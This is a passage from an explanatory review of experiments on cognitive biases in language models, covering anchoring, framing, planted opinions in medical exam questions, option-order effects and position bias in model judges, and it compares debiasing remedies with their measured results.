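### Seven remedies on two small models

Huang and colleagues compared more remedies, using questions that did not involve a negotiation or a forecaster. They generated candidate questions with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and human annotators selected those that models were unlikely to know the answer to, such as how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. Of the 100 questions, 60 use the higher-or-lower comparison, with anchors between half and twice the true value, and 40 use an unrelated number as the anchor.

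For most models, the researchers asked each question 100 times per version. They counted a comparison question as anchored if answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For questions with an unrelated number, they required answers with and without the number to differ significantly, and by more than 20% on average. The 20% threshold applies to changes in any direction, so a model can also exceed it if its answers shift away from the number or vary a lot.

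By these criteria, the share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5% for a tiny Qwen2.5 model to 22% for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. The share was 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 27.3% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, but the difference from GPT-4o is small, and the models differ in many other ways.

The researchers then tested remedies on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

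| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Instruction to think cautiously | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Relevant background fact | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Second attempt at the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| DoLa decoding, low layers | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| DoLa decoding, high layers | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Own criteria first | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The instruction to think cautiously and the second attempt both made things slightly worse. Neither mentioned the anchor, and the second attempt only asked the model to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one, so it was a weak form of self-review. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, gave a small improvement in both. Its true effect may be larger, because the overall figure includes the training questions at their original scores. DoLa, which chooses words by contrasting an early layer's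 predictions with the last layer's, had little effect.

The worst result came from giving Llama a background fact, which was meant to help it work out the answer without stating the answer. For a question about plastic waste in UK homes, the fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households. A fact like this puts another number in the prompt, and that number may have become an anchor itself.

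The last remedy, which Huang and colleagues call Anti-DP, produced the largest reduction. Like the instruction to consider the opposite, it gives the model a task instead of a goal. Its prompt begins, "Before accepting any given initial reference value, identify your independent criteria". The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning (roughly 100 words) about how it would assess the question without the reference value, and then answers again.

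The results differed greatly between the two kinds of question, which the totals don't show. On the comparison questions, the share of anchored answers fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. On questions with an unrelated number, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Perhaps the prompt's mention of a reference value led the models to treat the number from the slot machine as one. Or the extra reasoning may have made the answers vary more, which would raise the average difference even if the answers did not move towards the number.

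Huang and colleagues think reasoning helps because it adds other relevant information, which dilutes the anchor's influence. They found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the effect was mild. This is only a correlation, and the model may have mentioned the anchor less because the anchor barely affected it. Dilution would explain why the effect shrinks without disappearing. The anchor is still in the conversation while the model writes its supposedly independent criteria, so it can influence those too.

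### What the model already knows

Anchoring depends much more on how much information the model already has about the answer than on any of these remedies. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on the general-knowledge questions, because the model gave the answer it had learned. It was between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities, so the model roughly repeated the anchor.

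Some prompts also told the model that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias, but this did not reduce the effect. On the invented quantities, the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, when the model had no assigned personality. These prompts named the bias without asking the model to avoid it, so they were not full warnings. But naming a psychological effect can make a model much more biased. In a test of conformity, the same model never followed a unanimous group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named Solomon Asch's classic experiment. Two Llama models hardly reacted to the name. A warning usually names the bias too, and a model might take the name as a cue to act like a typical subject.

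Whether returning the anchor is an error depends on what else the model has to go on. Suppose its own estimate is m, with an uncertainty of σ (a standard deviation), and the anchor a comes from a source whose errors have a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × a + (1 − w) × m, where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

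The weight w is also the anchoring index of an ideal forecaster. It is 0 when the model has no uncertainty about the answer (σ = 0) and close to 1 when the model has no information about it (σ is very large). This matches both of Bose's results, and he gives this rational explanation equal standing with the explanation that the pattern is a bias. But if the number is random, s is effectively infinite, so w should be 0 no matter how little information the model has.

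By this standard, the index of 0.96 on the Ottawa question looks too high. If the model could predict the temperature to within about 8 degrees by itself, and a competent forecaster to within 4, the ideal index would be 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. An index of 0.96 is right only if the forecaster's errors are about a fifth as large as the model's, which is a lot to assume about an unknown player of a prediction game. It also can't be right for both Tom and Sally. Their forecasts are 16 degrees apart, so their errors average at least 8 degrees whatever the actual temperature. A model that sees only one forecast can't detect this. Another reason to put both forecasts in the prompt, then, is that their disagreement shows that neither is very reliable.

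When asked to estimate an invented quantity, a person might reasonably repeat the only figure available, assuming the asker had a reason to mention it. It would often be better to say that there isn't enough information, but these experiments discourage that answer. Huang and colleagues told the models that they could not refuse to answer. Lou and Sun asked for "an educated guess" because GPT-4 had sometimes declined to make a prediction. A developer who lets the model decline would avoid some anchored answers but would have no estimate for those questions.

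An experiment has to vary the source of the number to separate evidence from bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), the same number comes either from a random generator or from a reliable source. A model should disregard the number if it is random and follow it if the source is reliable, so any shift toward the random number is a bias, even if the model knows nothing about the question.

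Bose tested only the two extremes, but most questions people ask a model fall between them. Human subjects anchor substantially even with partial knowledge. For language models, confidence may matter more than accuracy. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman found in 2026 that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits the formula, in which σ is the model's own uncertainty, not its actual error.

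A developer can't measure that confidence just by checking whether the model gives the same answer every time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each gave the same answer to the Ottawa question in all 30 runs without a forecast, yet both moved most of the way to the forecast when shown one. GPT-4's answer without a forecast was always 68, last week's temperature, so it was probably copying the number from the prompt.

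### Newer models

More recent models still show anchoring. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines how many errors models report when the prompt states an error count that is correct, too low or too high. It uses its own sensitivity score to measure the change from a prompt without a count. When the stated count was too low, the score was 1.93 for GPT-5.4, 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older GPT-4o scored 0.75, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

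Gemini 3.1 never scored above 0.12, but this doesn't show better judgment, because both Gemini models in the test still reported too few errors when the prompt supplied a count. Following a false count is harder to defend than returning an anchor for an invented quantity, because the model can check the count against the material it was given.

More reasoning is not a reliable remedy either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios, five of which tested anchoring. The study varied how many tokens the models could use to think before answering. Anchoring was clearly present, and more thinking did not reliably reduce it. In one respect this comparison is cleaner than the one between QwQ and Qwen2.5, because it switches thinking on and off within the same model for GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku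 4.5. But the models' token use often did not follow the limit. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average even when it could use 8,192, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of very long reasoning.

Kraishan also tried an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). This instruction draws attention to the anchor, whereas a request to ignore the anchor directs attention away from it. The instruction would be easy to test on more questions.

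For the newest models, the closest evidence concerns documents instead of numbers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a small search tool and questions about fictional people and events. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when a document supporting it appeared before one supporting the right answer than when the order was reversed. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 45.5 points. When the prompt supplied all the evidence, the order made no difference to either model. This resembles the success of showing both forecasts, but the two versions also differed in other ways. In the search version, the models had only three tool calls and saw short excerpts until they opened a document.

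In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but did not lower Claude Opus 5's. Xiao and Yu then told models to look for evidence against the suggestion or to read both sides. In some cases, the models opened the opposing evidence more often but became less accurate. In others, accuracy improved with little change in what they opened.

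## Experiments that change the framing or the order of the facts

A developer can delete an anchor from a prompt but still has to word the facts somehow and list the options in some order. When a cue can't be removed, the developer can warn the model about the cue, show it examples of the error, or have it restate the question before answering. Researchers have tried all three methods on models that answer questions themselves rather than grade other models' answers.

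### Planted opinions in medical questions

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer to each of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. In one version, most of the doctor's colleagues believed the wrong answer. In others, the patient was convinced of it, or the doctor had recently diagnosed a similar patient with it. The benchmark, BiasMedQA, has seven such sentences, and the researchers tested six models on it.

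GPT-4, the strongest model, answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly. GPT-3.5 answered 49.7% correctly, but only 23.9% when colleagues favoured a wrong answer, which is about the score expected from guessing on questions with four or five options.

The researchers then compared three remedies. "Bias education" is a warning specific to each bias. The warning about recent cases is that each patient is unique and that "recent cases should not overshadow individual assessment". The one-shot remedy shows the model a sample question with a planted sentence and a wrong answer, labeled as an example of the bias. The few-shot remedy adds a second example with the right answer.

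The table shows two of GPT-4's largest gains, as percentages of correct answers.

| Planted sentence and remedy | Original question | Planted sentence | Planted sentence and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors usually diagnose this as X; warning | 72.7 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X; one example | 72.7 | 67.9 | 74.2 |

Other models gained less, with Mixtral and GPT-3.5 improving only marginally when given the warning. PaLM 2's safety filters blocked 94.4% of its answers when the prompt included one example and 99.5% when it included two. The examples also led Llama 2 and a smaller medical model to give more nonsensical replies, perhaps because the longer prompts strained their limited context windows.

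*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, the journal version of the study, reports that accuracy with the remedies did not match accuracy without the planted sentences. GPT-4 is an exception, with 74.2% against 72.7% without the planted sentences. This small difference could be due to chance, but the remedies could also give the model an advantage, because the planted sentence always names a wrong option. The one-shot example teaches the model to distrust the named option, which leaves one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

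The design may also explain why a warning worked better here than it did against anchors. The warning only has to push the model away from one option, not shift an estimate by the right amount. Like Yin and colleagues' test with fabricated citations, this one doesn't penalize over-correction. In practice, though, colleagues are often right, and a diagnosis that is common among similar patients is more likely to be correct, so a model that ignored both would diagnose patients less accurately.

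The choice of model may matter more than the prompt. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) describes tests of 45 models on 220 decision scenarios written by psychologists. The models' answers were consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. At best, larger models reduced these biased answers by 39.5% and more specific prompts reduced them by 14.9%.

### Rewriting the prompt

Writing a separate warning and examples for every bias takes work, and the developer has to know which biases to expect. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues proposed a method they call self-help, in which the model rewrites the biased prompt. Their framework, BiasBuster, includes 13,465 prompts for testing biases in high-stakes decisions. They compared self-help with other remedies, including prompts that alert the model to possible bias, and reported that it reduces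 bias effectively without hand-written examples for each type.

Suppose a user writes, "With this treatment, 400 of 600 patients die. Should the hospital adopt it?" The model might first change the opening sentence to "With this treatment, 200 of 600 patients survive and 400 die," then answer the revised question in a second call. If the second call doesn't contain the original, the one-sided wording can't directly affect the answer.

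That makes rewriting partly a procedural fix, but the model still has to identify which part of the prompt could bias it. It may leave in a subtle cue or delete a fact that matters. In a BiasMedQA question, for example, it would have to classify the colleagues' opinion as a distraction or as evidence. Rewriting also can't remove order effects, because one fact still has to come first. One advantage over a warning is that a person can check what changed in the prompt, whereas a warning's effect is visible only in the answers.

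*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) reports that existing debiasing methods worked well on prompts with a single bias but less well on prompts with several. It criticises self-help for rewriting the prompt without diagnosing the bias first or refining the result afterwards. In its proposed method, the model checks the prompt for bias, analyses any it finds, rewrites the prompt, and can then repeat these steps. This gave higher average accuracy than the earlier methods. But if the model misses a bias during diagnosis, the rewritten prompt will probably still contain it.

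Recognising a bias may not be the main obstacle to correcting it. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a single prompt, meant for any bias, that gets the model to question its own output. The paper notes that GPT-4o can describe omission bias (the preference for harmful inaction over harmful action) and can recognise it in its own answers. GPT-4o therefore meets the first condition that Wilson and Brekke set out for people, which is awareness of the bias, but it must also know how far to move its answer.

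### One instruction for 30 biases

A single general instruction would be the simplest remedy if it worked across many biases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). They are not the team that studied anchoring with synthetic data. They sorted biases into four families: judgment, such as anchoring; information processing, such as sensitivity to the order of two answers; social stereotypes; and response habits, such as choosing the first option in a survey.

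The judgment questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and cover 30 biases, including framing, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager and estimates, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely a new line of cleaning products is to succeed. The second prompt adds a trigger, a piece of information meant to cause the bias. Here the trigger is that another company's similar products recently raised its market share by 25%.

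The debiasing instruction for this family begins, "Think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes." The model is also told to evaluate all options fairly. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Meaning | Match without instruction (%) | Match with instruction (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
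| Illusion of control | Overrating one's influence on events | 16.5 | 24.2 | +7.7 |
| Framing effect | Different answers to different wordings | 17.7 | 24.3 | +6.6 |
| Negativity bias | Giving bad information too much weight | 30.8 | 19.2 | −11.6 |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently by source or purpose | 33.4 | 16.8 | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | Selling winning investments and keeping losing ones | 82.4 | 62.8 | −19.6 |
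| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving immediate rewards too much weight | 42.8 | 21.8 | −21.0 |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues label the two columns of percentages "Biased" and "Neutral". These labels are easy to misread because the prompts for both columns contain the trigger. Only the "Neutral" prompts also contain the instruction. The percentages, which they call accuracy, are the share of answers that match the model's answer to a control prompt with neither the trigger nor the instruction.

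A lower match therefore doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of success in the control prompt and 70% when the prompt includes the trigger. The instruction makes its estimates more cautious, so it answers 50% with or without the trigger. The instruction has removed the trigger's effect, but the answer still counts as wrong because it differs from the control answer of 60%. To detect this, the researchers would need a fourth prompt with the instruction and no trigger. The phone book experiment on people also lacked this control.

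The researchers suggest that the instruction may interfere with valid rules of thumb in financial decisions and decisions over time. That is possible, but it can't be tested with these numbers, because an answer that matches the control answer isn't necessarily good. The five largest losses also included negativity bias and the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgment of others, so the pattern isn't limited to those subjects.

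A simpler explanation is that the instruction changes the answers with or without the trigger. A model told to consider "expected outcomes" might well give more weight to a larger reward next year, even without the trigger. The match for the disposition effect also had more room to fall because it started at 82.4%, but a high starting level can't explain the drops for mental accounting and hyperbolic discounting, which started much lower.

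The instruction may also fail to exclude the trigger, because the other company's success is an objective fact and at least weak evidence that such products sell. A model that follows the instruction literally should take that success into account.

The gain on framing is less certain than the largest losses. If each percentage rests on 300 answers, 100 from each model, the 6.6-point gain is only about two standard errors, while the loss on hyperbolic discounting is more than five. The framing gain is also among the five best of 30 results, and some results of that size would occur by chance. Even with the instruction, fewer than a quarter of the answers in the framing test matched the control.

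Across all 30 judgment biases, the instruction lowered the match by 4.4 points. In the social family, a different instruction, which told the model to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if unsure, raised accuracy by 5.9 points. That instruction came close to giving the model the answer, because on the ambiguous questions used for scoring, the correct answer was always that the facts didn't settle the matter.

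### Asking for the opposite framing

Social bias can itself depend on framing. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, give the example of "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", which express much the same stereotype. They measured how much a model's bias differs between positive and negative wordings:

framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

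BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The scenarios used here don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option is "Unknown". The bias score is positive if the model's wrong answers tend to follow the stereotype, negative if they tend to go against it, and zero if the model always answers "Unknown". On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. The average of the two scores is only 7.4, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss most of the problem.

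The direction of the effect depends on the task. Models were usually more biased under negative wording on BBQ, but gave more harmful answers under positive wording on DoNotAnswer-Framed, a set of open-ended questions. Lim and colleagues suggest models find it harder to recognise a stereotype as harmful when it sounds favourable. Warning models to be especially careful with negative wording would help on BBQ but would not address the larger problem on DoNotAnswer-Framed.

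Their remedy, DeFrame, works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question, then identifies whether its wording is positive or negative and restates it in the opposite way. For example, "Who is the rude guest?" might become "Who is the polite guest?"
2. The model uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer.
3. The model revises its first answer according to the guideline.

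DeFrame takes four calls per question. Averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% and the bias score by 93%. Lim and colleagues compared it with simpler prompts that need one to three calls, including instructions to treat groups equally, requests for step-by-step reasoning, and self-revision. All of these reduced the disparity on BBQ, but by less than DeFrame. On DoNotAnswer-Framed, they reduced harmful answers overall but often left a gap between the wordings. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, they sometimes helped and sometimes made the results worse.

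Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows the absolute value of the framing disparity for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns of figures are from BBQ, and the last is from DoNotAnswer-Framed.

| Steps included | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
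| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Revision, guideline and opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Revision alone removed most of the disparity for disability and race but increased it for gender. The opposite framing, the method's main idea, made a large difference only for disability. Lim and colleagues conclude that only the full method reduces disparity consistently. But for this model, a developer could get much of the benefit with two calls instead of four.

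Revision worked very well here, although asking for a second attempt did not reduce anchoring in small models. One likely reason is that "Unknown" is always the correct answer to these BBQ questions. A model that becomes more cautious will choose it more often under both wordings, which lowers both the bias score and the disparity. The 92% and 93% reductions could therefore reflect either more caution or better judgment. Testing the model on questions with enough information for a definite answer would show whether it had become too reluctant to give one.

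The method also relies on the model to restate the question without changing its meaning. This is easy with "200 survive" and "400 die", because each number determines the other. But "more emotional" is not the opposite of "more rational", and someone could consistently accept one claim and reject the other. Forcing the two answers to agree could then introduce an error.

Yes-or-no decisions would allow a more procedural fix. According to Lim and colleagues, Echterhoff and colleagues found that models' answers changed depending on whether a question asked about acceptance or rejection. A developer could ask in one call whether to accept an applicant and in another whether to reject them, then combine the answers as in a swap. A general tendency to say yes would favour the applicant in one call and count against them in the other, so it would cancel out if it were equally strong in both.

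### The order of options and examples

Survey questions show how easily researchers can confuse the effect of a warning with the effect of a change in option order. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave their three models opinion questions, such as whether the average American family's standard of living will get better, stay about the same or get worse. The models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time. A model with no position preference would pick it 36.8% of the time, given the mix of questions with two to five options.

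Their remedy for this family had the largest effect, an improvement of 40.5 points on a measure they call position independence. The prompt included a note that the options were in random order. But in their example, they had also reshuffled the options, so that "Stay same" came first instead of "Get better".

The reshuffling alone could account for much of the improvement. If a model predicts that living standards will rise, it will choose "Get better" wherever that option appears. This looks like a preference for the first option only in the original order, where "Get better" comes first. To isolate the effect of the note, the researchers would have to compare shuffled questions with and without it.

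Another of their results suggests that the note did little. In the information-processing family, models compared two answers from AI assistants. A much stronger warning told them that the order was random and irrelevant and asked them not to let position influence them, yet position independence fell by 0.9 points. The tasks differ, so this is only indirect evidence, but a mild note seems unlikely to work so much better than an explicit warning.

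The measure itself is also a poor fit for questions with more than two options:

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first-option choices − 0.5|

A model that picks the first option half the time gets a perfect score on this metric, although the unbiased rate here is 36.8%, which scores only 0.74. A first-option rate of 78% scores 0.44. Adding 40.5 points raises that to about 0.85, which corresponds to a rate of either 58% or 42%. Both are above 36.8%, so some position bias may remain even after this large improvement.

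A purely procedural fix is to ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. With three options, three orders are enough to put each option in each position once: XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Suppose that, on the log scale, a model prefers X by 0.4, has no preference between Y and Z, and has a bias of 1.0 towards whichever option comes first. The table shows the probability that it chooses each option.

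| Order of options | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| YZX | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| ZXY | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Without position bias | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In every order, the first option is the most likely choice. A developer who recorded only that choice would get one vote each for X, Y and Z. As with pairs, the average identifies the preferred option but slightly understates the preference. Averaging on the log scale would avoid this understatement.

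Rotating the options needs only as many calls as there are options, so five options take five calls, compared with 120 for every possible order. But rotation mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In the three orders above, Y comes directly after X twice, and X never comes directly after Y. If an option looks better next to a weak alternative, rotation won't fully cancel that effect. Some options also have a natural order, such as "better", "the same" and "worse". A developer can reverse such a scale without making the question odd, but the middle option stays in the middle.

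The harm from an order effect depends on the options. If two are equally good, a model may use their order to break the tie. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) separates such cases from real distortions of judgment by classifying preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent. It reports that order can lead models to choose a strictly worse option, and that position biases are typically stronger than gender biases.

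*Fragile Preferences* also proposes using temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, to recover the underlying preference. In the example above, a model at a temperature of 0 would pick the first option every time, because it always gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its choices would follow the probabilities in the table, so repeated runs in all three orders would reveal the preference for X. Repeated runs in a single order would still show the position bias.

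Order can also complicate the use of examples as a remedy. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) varied where the worked examples stood relative to the user's message and the system prompt, the developer's general instructions to the model. They tested tasks ranging from classification to summarization and reasoning, and found that moving the examples could drastically change predictions and accuracy. When a developer adds an example of a biased answer, as in BiasMedQA, any effect may therefore come from the example's position as well as its lesson. To separate the two, the developer would have to test the same example in more than one place and compare it with an ordinary example that doesn't mention bias.

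## Experiments that show a judge the same two answers in both orders

A model judge that compares two answers is in effect answering a multiple-choice question with two long options. Researchers test it for position bias by swapping the order of the answers. In one of the first such tests, on MT-Bench in 2023, the judge's prompt already included a warning against position bias.

### The warning in MT-Bench

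Zheng and colleagues tested Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. For each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, they had GPT-3.5 write two answers, so neither came from a stronger model. They then showed the judges every pair in both orders.

The default prompt instructed the judge to "avoid any position biases" and not to let the order of the answers influence its decision. It included similar warnings about the length of the answers and the names of the assistants, and it required a short explanation before the verdict. All three judges still had a strong position bias. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 wrote that the first answer was more detailed, then wrote that the other answer was more detailed after the two were swapped.

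The table shows the results for four prompts, as percentages of pairs. The last two columns show how often the judge favoured a position instead of an answer. Some rows add up to less than 100 because the judge sometimes ignored the required format.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-v1 | Short, no warning | 22.5 | 75.0 | 2.5 |
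| Claude-v1 | Assistants renamed | 56.2 | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Claude-v1 | Worked examples | 63.7 | 21.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Short, no warning | 38.8 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Assistants renamed | 51.2 | 38.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Worked examples | 55.0 | 16.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 | Short, no warning | 62.5 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | Assistants renamed | 66.2 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
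| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 77.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The short prompt is the closest thing to a control without the warning. Out of 80 pairs per judge, the default prompt gave one more consistent pair than the short prompt for Claude-v1, six more for GPT-3.5 and two more for GPT-4. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 is only about one standard error if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent.

Most of the bias remained, but the comparison can't isolate the warning's effect because the short prompt also leaves out the request for an explanation. The explanation may have reduced the bias, in which case the warning did even less. Or it may have increased the bias, since later work on pairwise judgments found that written reasoning can widen the gap between the two orders.

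The warning about names didn't work for Claude-v1 either. In the default prompt the first answer always belongs to "Assistant A", so a preference for that name looks like a preference for the first position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency more than doubled and its remaining bias was towards the second answer. Renaming hardly affected GPT-4. Swapping the answers corrects for both preferences, as long as the names stay with the positions.

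Worked examples helped more than the warning did. The researchers added three sample judgments to the prompt, one won by the first answer, one won by the second and one tied. Consistency rose for all three judges, but most of GPT-3.5's inconsistent verdicts now favoured the second position, whereas nearly all had favoured the first with the default prompt. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as before, so its greater consistency did not make it noticeably more accurate. The longer prompts also made each call four times as expensive, while judging both orders only doubles the cost.

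Asking the judge to score each answer instead of picking a winner raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2% to 55.0% but lowered GPT-4's from 65.0% to 51.2%.

Training can change a judge more than any of these prompts do. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, was consistent on at most 16.2% of pairs. After fine-tuning on 20,000 human votes, it reached 65.0%, the same as GPT-4 with the default prompt. Part of the gain came from format. Vicuna had often given replies that the software could not read, and the fine-tuned version only had to choose one of three labels.

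### Agreement after swap-and-tie

For the rest of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues used swap-and-tie, which records a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Their finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time excludes those pairs. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched 85% of the 859 human votes where both it and the human picked a winner. With ties and contradictions included, it matched 66% of 1,343 votes. Human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time on the first measure and 63% on the second, so GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the 85% figure overstates how often its verdict on a new pair will match a human's.

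The same rule makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. The results below show how the three judges did on about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, counting only cases where both judge and user picked a winner.

| Judge | Votes with a winner | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,944 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,567 | 83% |
| Claude-v1 | 1,475 | 84% |

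Claude-v1 had by far the strongest position bias in the earlier test, yet its agreement here is only three points below GPT-4's. The two judges differ mostly in how many votes remain, because swap-and-tie leaves a strongly biased judge with fewer winners. The remaining pairs are probably also easier, which raises agreement.

Consistency is generally a poor guide to accuracy. Judges were consistent on 86% of pairs about mathematics and only 36% of pairs about the humanities. But in a separate test on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments, even though it could often solve the same problems when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to three. Swapping the answers would not have revealed these errors, because a judge can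 accept a wrong answer in either position.

### A warning that backfired

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes newer tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight models asked to choose between "Response A" and "Response B" picked B about 61% of the time. Small changes to the wording or the labels could move this share by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Labels without a natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often left a noticeable preference.

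The tests also included an instruction to "avoid any position biases", a phrase also used in the MT-Bench prompt. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. Its effects were different with other labels. In one set-up that was more balanced without the instruction, the models chose option A only 26.6% of the time when it was added.

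If the split in that set-up had been exactly even, the warning would have lowered the log-odds of choosing the first option by about 1.0, nearly as much as in the invented example earlier. These judges mostly favoured the second option already, so such a change would make their bias worse. Models may have learned that position bias usually means favouring the first option, and so shift towards the second even when they already favour it. But this doesn't explain why the effect depended on the labels.

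Padolsey's post gives no number of trials, no margins of error and no separate results for each model. A 5-point change would be about one and a half standard errors with 400 judgments per condition, which could easily be chance, but more than four standard errors with 4,000. An average over several models could also hide improvements in some of them. The project has published its code, so other researchers can run the tests with more trials.

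Still, none of the three tests of this kind of warning found a large benefit. The MT-Bench warning came with a small gain at best, and the explicit warning in *CogBias* slightly lowered position independence.

### How the gap in quality affects consistency

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of judges from 2023 and 2024, collecting more than 100,000 judgments from 15 judges (more than 150,000, according to the abstract). On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared ten models with a human baseline.

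The researchers first tested whether the judges' verdicts varied at random by repeating a sample of comparisons three times in the same order, at a temperature of 1. Most judges gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time, and the most consistent did so more than 95% of the time. Random variation therefore can't explain most of their reversals when the answers were swapped.

Their measure of lean, preference fairness, starts from this formula:

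raw score = (reversals towards second × their share of all reversals) − (reversals towards first × their share of all reversals)

For pairs, if s reversals favour the second position and f favour the first, the raw score, (s² − f²) ÷ (s + f), simplifies to s − f. The researchers then rescale it so that −1 means the judge always picks the first answer and +1 means it always picks the second. In the 2023 test with the default prompt, Claude-v1 scores −0.75 and GPT-4 scores −0.25.

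The table shows six of the 15 judges. Negative numbers for lean mean a preference for the first position.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
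| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

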